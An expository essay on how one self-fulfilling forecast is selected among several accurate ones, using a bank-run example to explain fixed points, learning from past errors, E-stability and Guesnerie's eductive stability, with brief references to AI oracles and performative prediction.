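# How one self-fulfilling forecast is selected when several would be accurate

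## Why several forecasts of one event can all be accurate

A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about the outcome it describes. In the textbook case, an agency publishes the probability that a bank will fail within the year, and the bank's depositors read it. If the probability is low, most of them leave their money in place and the bank carries on as before. If it is high, many of them withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of its deposits out for years at a time, so it has to sell loans at a loss to pay them, and a failure that was unlikely becomes likely. Because the published probability affects whether the bank fails, several different probabilities could each be accurate if published. This leaves open which one the agency will announce. Economists and game theorists have studied such questions for decades under the name of equilibrium selection, and computer scientists have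 encountered them again in systems trained to predict.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a run on a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is solvent and thriving when an unexpected queue forms at the tellers' windows. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and the resulting run makes the rumour true within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that changes behaviour in a way that makes it come true. An accurate self-fulfilling forecast doesn't have to start out false, because it already accounts for the effects of its own publication, so nobody who relies on it is mistaken at any point.

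### One bank, three accurate forecasts

Let p be the published forecast, a probability of failure between 0 and 1. The reaction function f gives the true probability of failure once p is public. It reflects everything that affects whether the bank fails, including the quality of its loans, how many depositors follow the news, how quickly they panic, and how far they trust the agency. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, lists this trust among the things a forecaster would have to know and often does not. A fixed point is a forecast p for which f(p) = p. If the agency announces such a forecast, the bank fails with exactly the announced probability once depositors have responded.

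Take as a running example the function

f(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.8).

The product on the right is zero exactly when p is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8. So f(0.1) = 0.1, f(0.4) = 0.4 and f(0.8) = 0.8, and every other forecast is inaccurate.

| Published forecast p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability f(p) | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.892 |

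If an agency publishes a 0.2 probability that the bank will fail, the bank then fails with probability 0.188, so the forecast is slightly too high. A published forecast of 0.6 is slightly too low.

The slope of f measures how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the forecast. It is 0.79 at p = 0.1, 1.12 at p = 0.4 and 0.72 at p = 0.8. Raising the published figure by one percentage point therefore raises the true probability by 1.12 points near 0.4, but by less than one point near 0.1 and 0.8. This pattern follows from how the curve of f crosses the diagonal line on which outcome equals forecast. The crossings are the fixed points. The curve starts above the diagonal, at 0.032, and ends below it, at 0.892. If it crosses three times, it has to go down through the diagonal, back up through it and down again, so it is steeper than the diagonal at the middle crossing and less steep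 at the other two.

The agency cannot use accuracy to choose among the three forecasts. If it published 0.1 for each of a thousand separate banks with this reaction function, about 100 would fail. If it published 0.4, about 400 would, and if it published 0.8, about 800 would. An auditor who compared forecasts with results would find the agency accurate in all three cases, even though about 700 more banks would fail at 0.8 than at 0.1.

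Better information does not settle which forecast to publish either. More weather data should bring together two forecasters who disagree about the chance of rain, but two agencies that publish 0.1 and 0.8 for such a bank could agree on every fact about it, including the exact shape of f. An agency that knows f perfectly can identify the three accurate forecasts, but that knowledge gives it no reason to prefer one of them.

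Jobst Heitzig (2026) discusses a similar case in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. A founder asks an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the actual probability of success becomes that figure. The curve relating the actual probability to the announced one has slopes of 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79 at these points. Heitzig writes that "choosing among them is an act", since whichever figure the oracle gives, it sets the founder's chance of success on grounds that her question did not supply.

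### Coordination games and rational expectations

The bank's curve arises from what game theorists call a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by matching what the others do. Consider a bank with only two depositors, each with 100 dollars in it. If both stay, each ends up with 110. If only one withdraws, that depositor gets 100 and the other is left with 50. If both withdraw, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, and each gets 75. A depositor who expects the other to stay therefore does better by staying, since 110 is more than 100, while one who expects the other to withdraw does better by withdrawing, since 75 is more than 50.

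In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could gain by changing only their own action. Both depositors staying is one equilibrium, and both withdrawing is another. In a third, each depositor stays with probability 5/7. Staying and withdrawing then pay the same on average, about 93 dollars, so neither depositor has a reason to change. This equilibrium lies between the other two, as 0.4 lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and it looks just as unstable, because a depositor who thinks the other is even slightly more likely than 5/7 to stay does better by staying for certain.

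Economists extended the idea from actions to beliefs. People have rational expectations when everyone's forecast matches the outcome that those forecasts together produce, apart from unpredictable errors. John Muth introduced the concept in 1961, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces it to proofs about public forecasts that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon published in 1954. A fixed point of f is a simple case of rational expectations. When the depositors expect 0.8, their actions produce 0.8, so the result gives them no reason to change their forecast. The same is true of 0.1.

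Self-fulfilling forecasts differ from markets in who sets the general expectation, and the difference matters for selection. In a market, thousands of people each form their own expectation, and theories of equilibrium selection try to explain how they come to agree. When everyone believes a published forecast, the forecaster can set the expectation for all of them. The forecaster may have no deposit in the bank and nothing to gain or lose if the bank fails. In that case, a theory based on the players' gains and losses is little help in predicting what the forecaster will announce.

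### When an accurate forecast exists, and when it is the only one

The proofs of 1954 answered Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that economic forecasts with any authority would defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of how predictions change what they predict, illustrates the answer with a square and its diagonal. A point on the left edge marks the outcome when the forecast is 0, and a point on the right edge marks the outcome when the forecast is 1. Any unbroken line that joins the two points inside the square must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A continuous f on the interval from 0 to 1 therefore always has at least one fixed point.

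The argument depends on continuity, which critics have questioned. The philosopher Yotam Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, accepts the logic but doubts that its assumptions hold in many social cases. He cites Henshel's earlier suspicion that the theorem may be logically sound but apply to nothing. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a counterexample. Suppose the outcome is one percentage point more likely than forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and one point less likely when it is higher. The curve then jumps over the diagonal, so no single forecast is accurate. Thresholds produce such jumps in practice. For instance, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off. Perdomo proposes randomising between 0.5 and a slightly higher figure, which makes the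 forecast right on average. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a standard model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The number of accurate forecasts depends on how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. Between two fixed points, f has to rise by exactly as much as p does. If 0.1 and 0.4 are both fixed points, for example, f and p each rise by 0.3 between them. The average slope over that stretch is therefore 1, which is impossible if the slope stays below 1 throughout. So a continuous reaction function whose slope is everywhere smaller than 1 in size has exactly one fixed point. In the running example, the slope peaks at about 1.12, near p = 0.43. If depositors responded half as strongly to each change in the forecast, the peak would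 be 0.56 and only one accurate forecast would remain, though reducing their response by little more than a tenth would also leave only one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar result for trained models, which Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020. Let ε be how far the data shift when the model changes, γ be how sharply the error measure curves as the model's settings vary, and β be how much the slope of that measure changes with the data. If ε is smaller than γ/β, exactly one model is the best fit for the data that its own use produces, and repeated retraining converges to it.

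The direction of the response also matters. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits. If everyone is a hermit, f slopes downward and can meet the rising diagonal only once, so at most one forecast can be accurate. Three forecasts can be accurate only if there are trackers who respond strongly over at least part of the range.

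Real depositors may not track a forecast so closely. *Bank Failures* (2026) concludes that runs before deposit insurance were common but mostly brought down banks that were already insolvent. One reason it gives is that inattentive depositors weaken the influence depositors have on one another. Bank examiners of the time also rarely named runs as the main cause of a failure. The notable exception was the Great Depression, when Merton's story is set. For most banks in most years, then, the curve is probably too flat for more than one forecast to be accurate, and the running example describes a bank with unusually nervous customers.

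### Reached, rewarded or right

For a bank like that, "which forecast gets selected?" can mean at least three things, so people who give different answers are often answering different questions.

The fixed point that forecasters reach depends on how they revise their forecasts and where they start. An agency that first forecast 0.5 and kept revising toward the failure rate it observed would gradually raise its forecast to 0.8, even if everyone preferred 0.1.

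The best-scoring forecast need not be a fixed point, because a forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains both by being right and by making the outcome easy to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online analysis, makes this point. (A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, so long as the report does not affect the outcome.) On Perdomo's jumping curve, randomising around 0.5 is right on average but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst available, while announcing 0 or 1 is off by a percentage point and has an error of 0.01. Whether a trained system pursues the best score depends on the training. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, contrasts that pursuit with a method that leads the system to fixed points by giving it no credit for its own effect on the outcome.

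For the bank, 0.1 seems the obvious fixed point to choose, since it is as accurate as 0.8 and spares most of the depositors. But an agency that picks 0.1 for that reason is steering the outcome as well as reporting it, and not everyone will want it to have that power.

Several fields offer rival answers. In theories of learning, people revise their forecasts in response to past errors, which moves them toward some fixed points and away from others. In theories of reasoning, the selection depends on what people could work out in advance, knowing the situation and knowing that everyone else is working it out too. Macroeconomists often keep the forecasting rule that uses the fewest variables, or rule out any path of expectations that would explode. Game theorists favour the equilibrium that is better for everyone, the one that is safer when nobody is sure of the others, or the only one left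 once each player sees the conditions with a small private error. A random public signal unrelated to the bank can also select a forecast, provided that people expect one another to follow it. Or one option may simply stand out, sometimes because a published forecast draws attention to it. For a single trained predictor, the relevant factors are the score it receives, the data it learned from and the guess it started with. Some writers don't want the predictor to make the selection. They want people to fix a rule beforehand or, as Heitzig proposes, to have the oracle report a range of values instead of picking one.

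## Selection by learning from past errors

Theories of learning hold that people form forecasts by correcting earlier mistakes. Evans and McGough (2020) give the main argument in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*. Assuming rational expectations doesn't explain how people come to hold them. To work out the accurate forecast directly, people would need to know more about the economy than economists do, and everyone else would need to have worked it out too. If all the other farmers in a market expect last year's price again, a farmer who expects the rational-expectations price will be wrong. But anyone can compare old forecasts with results and adjust. If adjustment leads away from a fixed point, we should not expect that forecast to last, even though it would be accurate.

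The agency can only learn from past errors if it forecasts repeatedly, so suppose that every year it rates a large batch of banks like the one in the running example. It publishes one failure probability for all of them, and at the end of the year it sees what share failed.

### Repeated correction

The simplest method is to publish last year's failure rate as this year's forecast. If p(t) is the forecast in year t, then p(t+1) = f(p(t)). An agency that starts at 0.5 sees 51.2% of the banks fail, so it publishes 0.512. The next year 52.5% fail, and the year after that 54%. Its forecast reaches 0.67 after ten years and 0.79 after twenty. If the agency starts at 0.3 instead, its forecast falls to 0.18 after ten years and 0.11 after twenty.

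The difference comes from the slope of f, because each round of correction multiplies a small error by the slope at the nearby fixed point. Errors shrink each year near 0.1 and 0.8, where the slope is below 1. Near 0.4 they grow by 12% a year, so an agency that starts one point away from 0.4 is about ten points away after twenty years. A fixed point is stable under repeated correction if the slope there is between −1 and 1.

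The running example therefore has two stable fixed points, 0.1 and 0.8. Since f rises all the way from 0 to 1, a forecast below 0.4 can't jump over it. The basin of attraction of 0.1, meaning the set of starting forecasts that lead there, is everything below 0.4, and the basin of 0.8 is everything above. (Engineers who repeatedly retrain a machine-learning model on data that the model has influenced are running a similar process.)

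### Adjusting part of the way

A cautious agency might move only part of the way toward the latest result:

p(t+1) = p(t) + a[f(p(t)) − p(t)],

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If the slope of f at a fixed point is s, each round now multiplies a small error by 1 − a(1 − s). The error shrinks if s is below 1 and above 1 − 2/a.

Correcting only part of each error helps when expecting a higher outcome leads people to act in ways that lower it. *Understanding expectational coordination as a major intellectual challenge* (Guesnerie, 2020) describes farmers who choose how much to plant before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they plant a lot, and the large crop pushes the price down. Suppose the price is 10 dollars when they expect 10, and each extra dollar they expect lowers it by three dollars. If they expect 11, the price is 7. If they then expect 7, the price is 19, and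 the swings keep growing. If they instead correct a fraction a = 0.4 of their last error each time, their expectation goes from 11 to 9.4, then to 10.36, and eventually settles at 10. Guesnerie finds that the range of values of a that work shrinks toward zero as supply responds more strongly relative to demand, but a small enough value always works.

In the bank example, adjusting the forecast more cautiously doesn't make 0.4 stable. The slope there is 1.12, so each round multiplies an error by 1 + 0.12a, which is more than 1 for every positive a. A smaller a only slows the movement away from 0.4. An error doubles in about six years with a = 1 and in nearly sixty with a = 0.1.

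### Learning a forecasting rule

Forecasters usually look at more than last year's figure. They may have a rule, such as "4%, plus 10 points in a recession", and estimate the numbers in it from past data. Take a different group of banks, whose true probability of failure is

0.02 + 0.5 × forecast, plus 0.05 in a recession.

An agency that begins by ignoring recessions will find that failures are 5 percentage points more common in them. If it adds 5 points to its recession forecasts, depositors react and the gap widens to 7.5 points. If it then adds 7.5, the gap becomes 8.75. The process ends with a gap of 10 points and a rule that accurately forecasts 0.04 in ordinary years and 0.14 in recessions.

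Let θ stand for the numbers in the rule that forecasters use, and T(θ) for the numbers that would best fit the data produced while they use it. An accurate rule satisfies T(θ) = θ. The rule is E-stable, short for expectationally stable, if it recovers from small disturbances when it changes according to

dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ,

where τ is a stylised measure of time. In words, the rule moves gradually toward the one that its own data would support. When the rule is a single number, as in the running example, T is the same as f and the condition is that its slope is below 1. With several numbers, the real parts of the eigenvalues of T's matrix of slopes must all be below 1.

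An agency that averages all its past data changes its forecast less and less as observations accumulate, so the slope has no lower limit. The newest of t observations has a weight of 1/t, which makes averaging a form of partial adjustment with a = 1/t. After 100 observations, a is 0.01 and the lower limit, 1 − 2/a, has fallen to −199.

Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, connected this equation to how people might estimate a rule using least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. They proved that forecasters who use this method can settle only on a fixed point of T, and that whether they settle there depends on whether the point is stable under the equation. For the farmers' market, Evans and McGough state that people converge to the accurate rule with probability 1 if the slope is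 below 1, and with probability 0 if it is above 1.

### Two forecasts survive

In some models, learning leaves only one self-fulfilling forecast. Evans and Honkapohja's dictionary entry *learning in macroeconomics* describes an economy whose government prints money to cover part of its spending. Two steady inflation rates are consistent with accurate expectations. Only the lower rate is stable under learning, so learning selects it.

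The bank is a harder case because its equation for learning is a cubic, which can have more than one stable solution. In the simple linear models that economists had examined by the early 1990s, learning never left more than one robustly stable solution. Evans and Honkapohja (1994), in *Learning, convergence, and stability with multiple rational expectations equilibria*, found that this wasn't true in general. They studied economies in which people forecast two periods ahead. The equation for learning is then also a cubic, and where there are three simple solutions, the outer two can both be stable. Stable and unstable fixed points alternate in the same way for any smooth reaction function that crosses the diagonal cleanly, so two are stable when there are three fixed points, and three are stable when there are five.

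When learning from past errors could lead to more than one accurate forecast, past events determine which one is selected. Suppose two agencies rate identical banks. One starts after a calm decade with a forecast of 0.3, and the other starts just after a crisis with a forecast of 0.5. Twenty years later they publish about 0.11 and 0.79. Both have been accurate in recent years, so neither has reason in its data to change its forecast. The same could happen without an agency, in two towns where each depositor expects last year's failure rate to continue.

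Evans and Honkapohja concede in their dictionary entry that learning need not pick a unique equilibrium, but argue that it usually leaves far fewer plausible ones. A defender could add that dependence on history is a testable prediction and useful to policymakers. A government could guarantee deposits until forecasts have fallen from 0.8 to below 0.4, then withdraw the guarantee, and further correction would bring forecasts down to 0.1. However, predicting what an agency will announce then depends largely on knowing which forecast it started from.

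### Luck, speed and shocks

The starting forecast determines which forecast is selected only if chance plays no part. Suppose that the agency rates one bank at a time and always publishes the share of past banks that failed. If 3 of the first 10 failed, its forecast is 0.3, which tends to fall toward 0.1. But the next two banks have about one chance in ten of both failing. The share would then be 5 out of 12, or 0.417, which is past the boundary, so the forecast would tend toward 0.8 instead. Chance matters far less later on. After 300 failures in 1,000 banks, the forecast is also 0.3, but it would take 167 more failures in a row to cross the boundary.

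Raimond and Schapira (2008), in *On Some Generalized Reinforced Random Walk on Integers*, state the general theorem for processes of this kind. The share is certain to converge to a stable fixed point, and each one has some chance of being selected. The share never converges to 0.4, which is unstable. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains that this is because random fluctuations keep pushing the share slightly off an unstable point, and the drift away from that point can then outweigh any fluctuations that would bring it back.

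Convergence can be extremely slow, however. If 5 of the first 10 banks failed and luck plays no further part, the share will eventually approach 0.8, but it will take about 5,000 banks just to get from 0.5 to 0.6 because each new result changes the share so little. Halving the error in an estimate of an ordinary proportion takes four times as much data. Raimond and Schapira's proof of that rate requires a slope below 1/2, and the slopes at 0.1 and 0.8 are 0.79 and 0.72. Halving a small error here takes roughly 27 times as much data near 0.1 and 12 times as much near 0.8. An agency that learns this way could therefore never publish a forecast that is a fixed point in its whole existence.

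Forecasters can learn faster by giving recent results more weight, which also makes sense if they think the world may have changed. Evans and McGough say that models fitted to quarterly data typically keep a between 0.01 and 0.05. With a fixed at 0.05, the agency needs only about 120 banks to get from 0.5 to 0.6. But it never settles completely, and it can cross the boundary at any age. From 0.1, eight failures in a row would take it past 0.4. With a = 0.2, two would be enough. Instead of selecting one forecast for good, learning then produces long stays near 0.1 and 0.8 with occasional moves between them. (Game theorists have studied where such a process spends most of its time when mistakes are very rare, and often find that it is at the risk-dominant outcome.)

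Economists have used such crossings to explain real crises. *Learning and Macroeconomics* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2009) describes a model of hyperinflation by Albert Marcet and Juan Pablo Nicolini. In the model, expected inflation usually stays near a low, stable level. Occasionally a run of shocks pushes it past the unstable higher level, and inflation explodes until the government stabilises the currency. Larger average deficits make these episodes more frequent. According to Evans and McGough, this model fits South America's recurring hyperinflations well, while the same model with fully rational people does not.

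In another model that Evans and Honkapohja describe, enough pessimism sends an economy into a spiral of falling prices and output. But if the government promises to keep inflation above a certain floor, by cutting interest rates and then raising public spending if necessary, learning always leads back to the intended inflation rate. The government selects the forecast by changing how outcomes respond to expectations.

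Some proofs of convergence to one particular fixed point rule out crossings by assumption. Marcet and Sargent allow for a "projection facility", a device that makes forecasters ignore observations that would push their estimates outside a chosen region. Evans and McGough note that when there are several equilibria, proofs of certain convergence to one of them usually need this device. In the bank example, an agency with such a device might refuse to consider any forecast above 0.35. It would end up at 0.1, but mostly because of that refusal. Without the device, the theorems establish convergence only with high or positive probability.

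### Which rules people consider

E-stability also depends on which variables forecasters consider. In the earlier example, banks fail more often in recessions. If one year in five is a recession, an agency that doesn't consider recessions will settle on a forecast of 0.06 every year. This is right on average, but the true probability is 0.05 in ordinary years and 0.10 in recessions. An agency that does consider recessions publishes 0.14 in a recession, and 14% of the banks fail. The first agency's forecasts are less accurate, but only 10% of banks fail in recessions. Economists call the first agency's position a restricted perceptions equilibrium, because its forecast is the best available among the rules it considers.

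A solution can also become unstable when people consider more rules. Evans and Honkapohja (1994) call a solution weakly E-stable if it remains stable when people make errors about the variables it uses, and strongly E-stable if it also remains stable when they try extra variables that turn out to be irrelevant. Some solutions are only weakly E-stable.

Two rules can select different forecasts for the running example even when they use the same data and the same variable. Suppose 35% of the banks failed two years ago and 39% failed last year. An agency that repeats the latest figure publishes 0.39, and its forecasts then drift down to 0.1. An agency that expects half of the latest change to happen again publishes 0.41, sees 41.1% of the banks fail, and keeps raising its forecast until it reaches 0.8. Evans and McGough list both kinds of rule among those that people appear to use in experiments.

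Critics object that theorists who model learning could assume any learning rule they like. Evans and Honkapohja (2011), in *Learning as a Rational Foundation for Macroeconomics and Finance*, answer with what they call the cognitive consistency principle, which Evans and McGough summarise as the idea that people should be about as smart as economists. Economists forecast by fitting statistical models and updating them, so the people in their models should do that too.

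Marcet and Sargent admit that their forecasters rely on a "continually falsified assumption", since they treat the world as fixed while their own learning keeps changing it. The usual reply is that this error disappears as learning converges, but an agency's forecast that climbs from 0.5 toward 0.8 by repeated correction is too low every year for decades. A competent economist would notice the pattern long before the forecast converged, and might then try to work out where it was heading instead of waiting for the next error.

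Learning also doesn't explain the first forecast. A new agency has no past errors to correct, and a depositor who hears a rumour about her bank may have to decide that afternoon whether to withdraw her money. In the running example, the first forecast also determines which basin the agency starts in.

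## Selection by reasoning about what others expect

A depositor who has to decide this afternoon can try to work out what the other depositors will do, knowing that they are doing the same about her. In *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, Guesnerie (1992) argues that a self-fulfilling forecast is credible only if people could arrive at it this way. He calls such reasoning "eductive", a term from the game theorist Kenneth Binmore, who contrasted it with "evolutive" learning from repeated experience.

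Muth had defended rational expectations as a matter of self-interest. Accurate forecasts pay, so rational people should make them. Guesnerie objects, as theorists of learning do, that this holds only if everyone else has rational expectations too. (The mathematician Henri Poincaré had a similar worry in 1901, when he wrote to the economist Léon Walras that he could accept infinitely selfish people as a first approximation but had reservations about infinitely clairvoyant ones.)

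Guesnerie assumes that everyone knows how the market works and acts rationally on what they believe. Guesnerie also assumes that both facts are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. An equilibrium is eductively stable if it can be deduced from these assumptions alone.

### A price that farmers can work out

Guesnerie's main example is the market described earlier, in which many small farmers plant before they know the price. Suppose that at a price of p dollars buyers want 6 − 2p thousand tonnes, and that farmers who expect a price of p grow p thousand tonnes. Supply then equals demand at a price of 2. Nobody announces this price, and the farmers can't consult one another, but they can reason as follows:

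1. Nobody buys at a price above 3, so the price can't be higher than 3.
2. No farmer will plant for a price above 3, so the crop can't exceed 3 thousand tonnes. Buyers will take that much at 1.5, so the price can't be lower than 1.5.
3. Every farmer will therefore plant for a price of at least 1.5. The crop will be at least 1.5 thousand tonnes, and the price can't be higher than 2.25.
4. The crop then can't exceed 2.25 thousand tonnes, so the price can't be lower than 1.875.

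Each new limit is half as far from 2 as the one before, and only 2 is never ruled out. It takes seven steps after the first to get a limit within a cent of 2. Each step also requires another layer of knowledge. At step 2 a farmer relies on the others being rational and knowing the demand curve. At step 3 she relies on the others having completed step 2. At step 4 she relies on their having completed step 3, which requires them to know that everyone has completed step 2.

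Now suppose that farmers respond three times as strongly and grow 3p thousand tonnes. Supply equals demand at 1.2, which is still the only accurate forecast. The price still can't exceed 3, but farmers who expect 3 would grow 9 thousand tonnes, and buyers want only 6 thousand even when the crop is free. The price could therefore be anything from 0 to 3, and further reasoning doesn't narrow that range. A farmer might plant nothing because she expects a price of 0. She might expect 0 because she thinks the others expect 3, and they might expect 3 because they think everyone else expects 0. Everyone in this chain is rational, so farmers can't rule it out by reasoning about what others expect.

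Guesnerie proves that the narrowing leads to a single price if supply responds less than demand to a change in price, and fails if it responds more. The successive limits are the same as the prices that would occur if farmers expected last year's price every year, but here the farmers work them out by reasoning alone. With supply at 3p, farmers who learn from experience would still reach 1.2 if they corrected only half of each year's error, so that price is E-stable even though nobody can deduce it. Farmers who only reason can't make a similar partial correction, because they can't partly rule out a price that others might rationally expect.

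Farmers can deduce the price in more cases if some of them see what others have planted before planting their own crop. In his 2020 overview, Guesnerie notes that some wheat is planted in winter and some in spring. With two planting dates, supply can respond up to twice as strongly as demand before the reasoning fails. If half the farmers in the example plant in winter and the other half see that crop before they plant, everyone can deduce the price of 1.2 after all.

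### What survives when there are several equilibria

Game theorists call an action rationalizable if it survives this kind of repeated elimination. Each round deletes every action that is not a best response to anything the other players might still do. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced the concept separately in 1984. The actions in an equilibrium always survive, because each is a best response to the others. So if there are several equilibria, reasoning from common knowledge can never narrow them to one. For the two depositors with 100 dollars each, it eliminates nothing, because each depositor's best response is to do what the other does.

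To apply this to the running example, take away the agency, so that each depositor has to guess the probability of failure for herself. If everyone guesses p, the true probability is f(p). Assume also that no depositor is less inclined to withdraw when she thinks failure more likely. Even if everyone were certain that the bank was safe, it would fail with probability f(0) = 0.032, and even if everyone were certain that it was doomed, the probability would be f(1) = 0.892. All the depositors can work this out, so nobody will expect a figure outside that range. They can then apply f to the new limits, and so on:

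| Round of reasoning | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.892 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.837 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The narrowing stops at 0.1 and 0.8 because those are fixed points. All three accurate forecasts remain possible, as does every other value between 0.1 and 0.8. For example, the probability could be 0.6, which isn't a fixed point, if some depositors expected 0.1 and others expected 0.8. Some depositors would then be wrong even though none had reasoned badly.

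Guesnerie's *Strategic Substitutabilities versus Strategic Complementarities* (2005) describes the same pattern for any rising curve with three fixed points. He credits the general theory to several economists, including Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who studied games in which people want to do more of something when others do more of it. In such games, the highest and lowest outcomes that this reasoning cannot rule out are always equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, the highest and lowest outcomes must therefore be the same, and everyone can deduce it. In an ordinary year, for example, the banks from the previous section fail with probability 0.02 plus half the forecast. Depositors who know this can narrow the range from [0, 1] to [0.02, 0.52], then to [0.03, 0.28], and eventually to 0.04.

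In the farmers' market, by contrast, a farmer wants to plant less when others plant more, and people may be unable to deduce the equilibrium even when there is only one. *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts* (Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni, 2009) shows that people in such markets can deduce it if there is no two-step cycle, meaning a pair of outcomes each of which would follow if everyone expected the other. When supply is 3p, prices of 0 and 3 form such a cycle.

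### Starting from a shared belief

Even if people can't single out one forecast by reasoning from scratch, they might be able to if they start with a shared belief about roughly where the outcome will lie. Guesnerie (2002), in *Anchoring Economic Predictions in Common Knowledge*, sets out a local version of the test, which assumes it is common knowledge that the outcome will be close to a particular equilibrium. That equilibrium is locally eductively stable if people can deduce the exact outcome from that belief.

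In the running example, suppose that all depositors believe the probability of failure is between 0.35 and 0.45, and that all of them know this. They can work out that it will be between 0.344 and 0.456. This range is wider, so the shared belief doesn't guarantee its own truth, and further reasoning widens the range further. Near 0.1, reasoning narrows the range instead. A belief that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.15 implies that it is between 0.063 and 0.142, and the range keeps shrinking until only 0.1 is left. A range of 0.75 to 0.85 shrinks to 0.761 to 0.833 and then toward 0.8 in the same way.

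The local test therefore excludes 0.4 and keeps 0.1 and 0.8, as learning from past errors did. It also can't choose between the two that remain. The initial belief does the job that the starting forecast did for learning, and the depositors have to get it from somewhere. Guesnerie suggests that it could be a guess that people happen to share, or a limit that a government promises to enforce. If a government credibly promised to rescue enough banks to keep the failure rate below 35%, depositors could deduce that it would be 10%. The government would then not have to rescue any. (This holds only if the failure rate is predictable. In a crop market with unpredictable weather, as Guesnerie's 1992 article points out, a government that guarantees a minimum price will sometimes have to buy the crop.)

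Reasoning and learning can give different results when people respond to their expectations in opposite ways. Suppose a troubled bank offers higher interest rates. Most customers withdraw money when they expect trouble, but some deposit it. Each extra point in the first group's forecast raises the probability of failure by 0.9 points, and each extra point in the second group's lowers it by 0.5. If everyone has the same forecast, the overall slope is 0.4, and learning soon converges on the equilibrium. But someone who reasons about the others can't assume that they agree. If the first group's forecast is a point too high and the second group's is a point too low, the probability of failure rises by 1.4 points. The range of possible outcomes is then wider than the range of beliefs, so the equilibrium fails the test. In a one-dimensional case like this, Guesnerie's condition is that the sizes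 of the responses, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 1.

A published forecast removes this difficulty if everyone believes it, because they then all expect the same thing. If depositors are unsure whether the others believe it, they must again reason about what the others expect.

### An economy that nobody can deduce

One negative result concerns the real business cycle model, which macroeconomists have used since the 1980s to study how saving and investment affect the whole economy. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014) simplify the model in *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models* by leaving out random shocks and fixing the amount of labour. Households live forever and decide each year how much to consume and how much to save. Their savings become the economy's capital, and more capital means lower interest rates. The model has a single steady state, and the economy starts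 there.

Suppose it is common knowledge that capital will always stay within 1% of its steady level. The reasoning can start only if the households' plans then keep it there. Whether they do so in the first year depends on how strongly saving responds to expectations. If households expected capital to be 1% too high forever, they would expect low interest rates and save less, reducing the next year's capital by some percentage ξ. If ξ is less than 1, their plans keep capital within 1% of its steady level in the first year.

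Over enough years, mistaken expectations can always push capital outside the range that everyone was supposed to be sure of. Suppose ξ is 0.5, the interest rate is 5%, and households expect capital to be 1% above normal for ten years and normal after that. By the paper's formula, their plans would leave capital about 1.1% below normal in the tenth year, which is outside the range. With a smaller ξ this still happens, but households have to be wrong for longer. Evans and colleagues prove that no range avoids the problem, however narrow it is and even if its width varies from year to year, for any utility and production functions that meet the usual assumptions. The model's only steady state is therefore never eductively stable.

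The difficulty comes from the households' long horizons, since small errors about many future years add up. In similar models with short-lived people, the equilibrium often passes the test. However, the economists expect no such difficulty in Robert Lucas's model of asset prices, in which people also live forever but their beliefs can't change how much the assets produce.

Learning does much better in the same economy. With ξ = 0.5, households who revise their forecasts as they observe new data eventually return to the steady state, whatever weight they give those data. But if the weight is very small, capital leaves the 1% range before it returns.

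### Whether the test is too demanding

If people can't deduce the equilibrium of this model, which most macroeconomists consider well behaved, deduction may be the wrong test. In *Coordination of Expectations*, a review of this research, Desgranges (2014) calls eductive stability a strong criterion because it assumes no prior knowledge of what others expect. Guesnerie concedes that common knowledge of rationality goes far beyond ordinary rationality and amounts to "a strong form of collective rationality". A farmer who doubts that the others have reasoned past step 2 has no reason to go on to step 4. Weakening the assumption can also change what a model predicts. In *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge*, news about future policy has smaller effects on the economy when people aren't sure how others will respond to it.

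Guesnerie replies that the test requires much less than this to be informative. In its simplest form, it requires only that if everyone believes the outcome will be close to the equilibrium, it will be. Nobody has to think about anyone else's reasoning. The forecast of 0.4 fails even this version, since depositors who all expect something between 0.35 and 0.45 can produce 0.456. Nobody would have a reason to change their mind if it were common knowledge that the probability was exactly 0.4, but if depositors were sure only that it was very close to 0.4, their belief could prove false. An equilibrium that can't survive such a small doubt is a poor prediction, especially in a theory meant to rest on rationality.

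He also uses the test to find out where coordination is fragile. Opening a futures market, where traders can agree today on a price for next season's wheat, makes the equilibrium price less variable but harder to deduce. Two countries with predictable crop markets may lose that predictability when they start trading with each other, even though both gain from trade if prices settle. In some financial markets, people can deduce the equilibrium only if prices aren't too informative. When traders expect the price to be very informative, they rely less on their own information, so the price reflects less of it.

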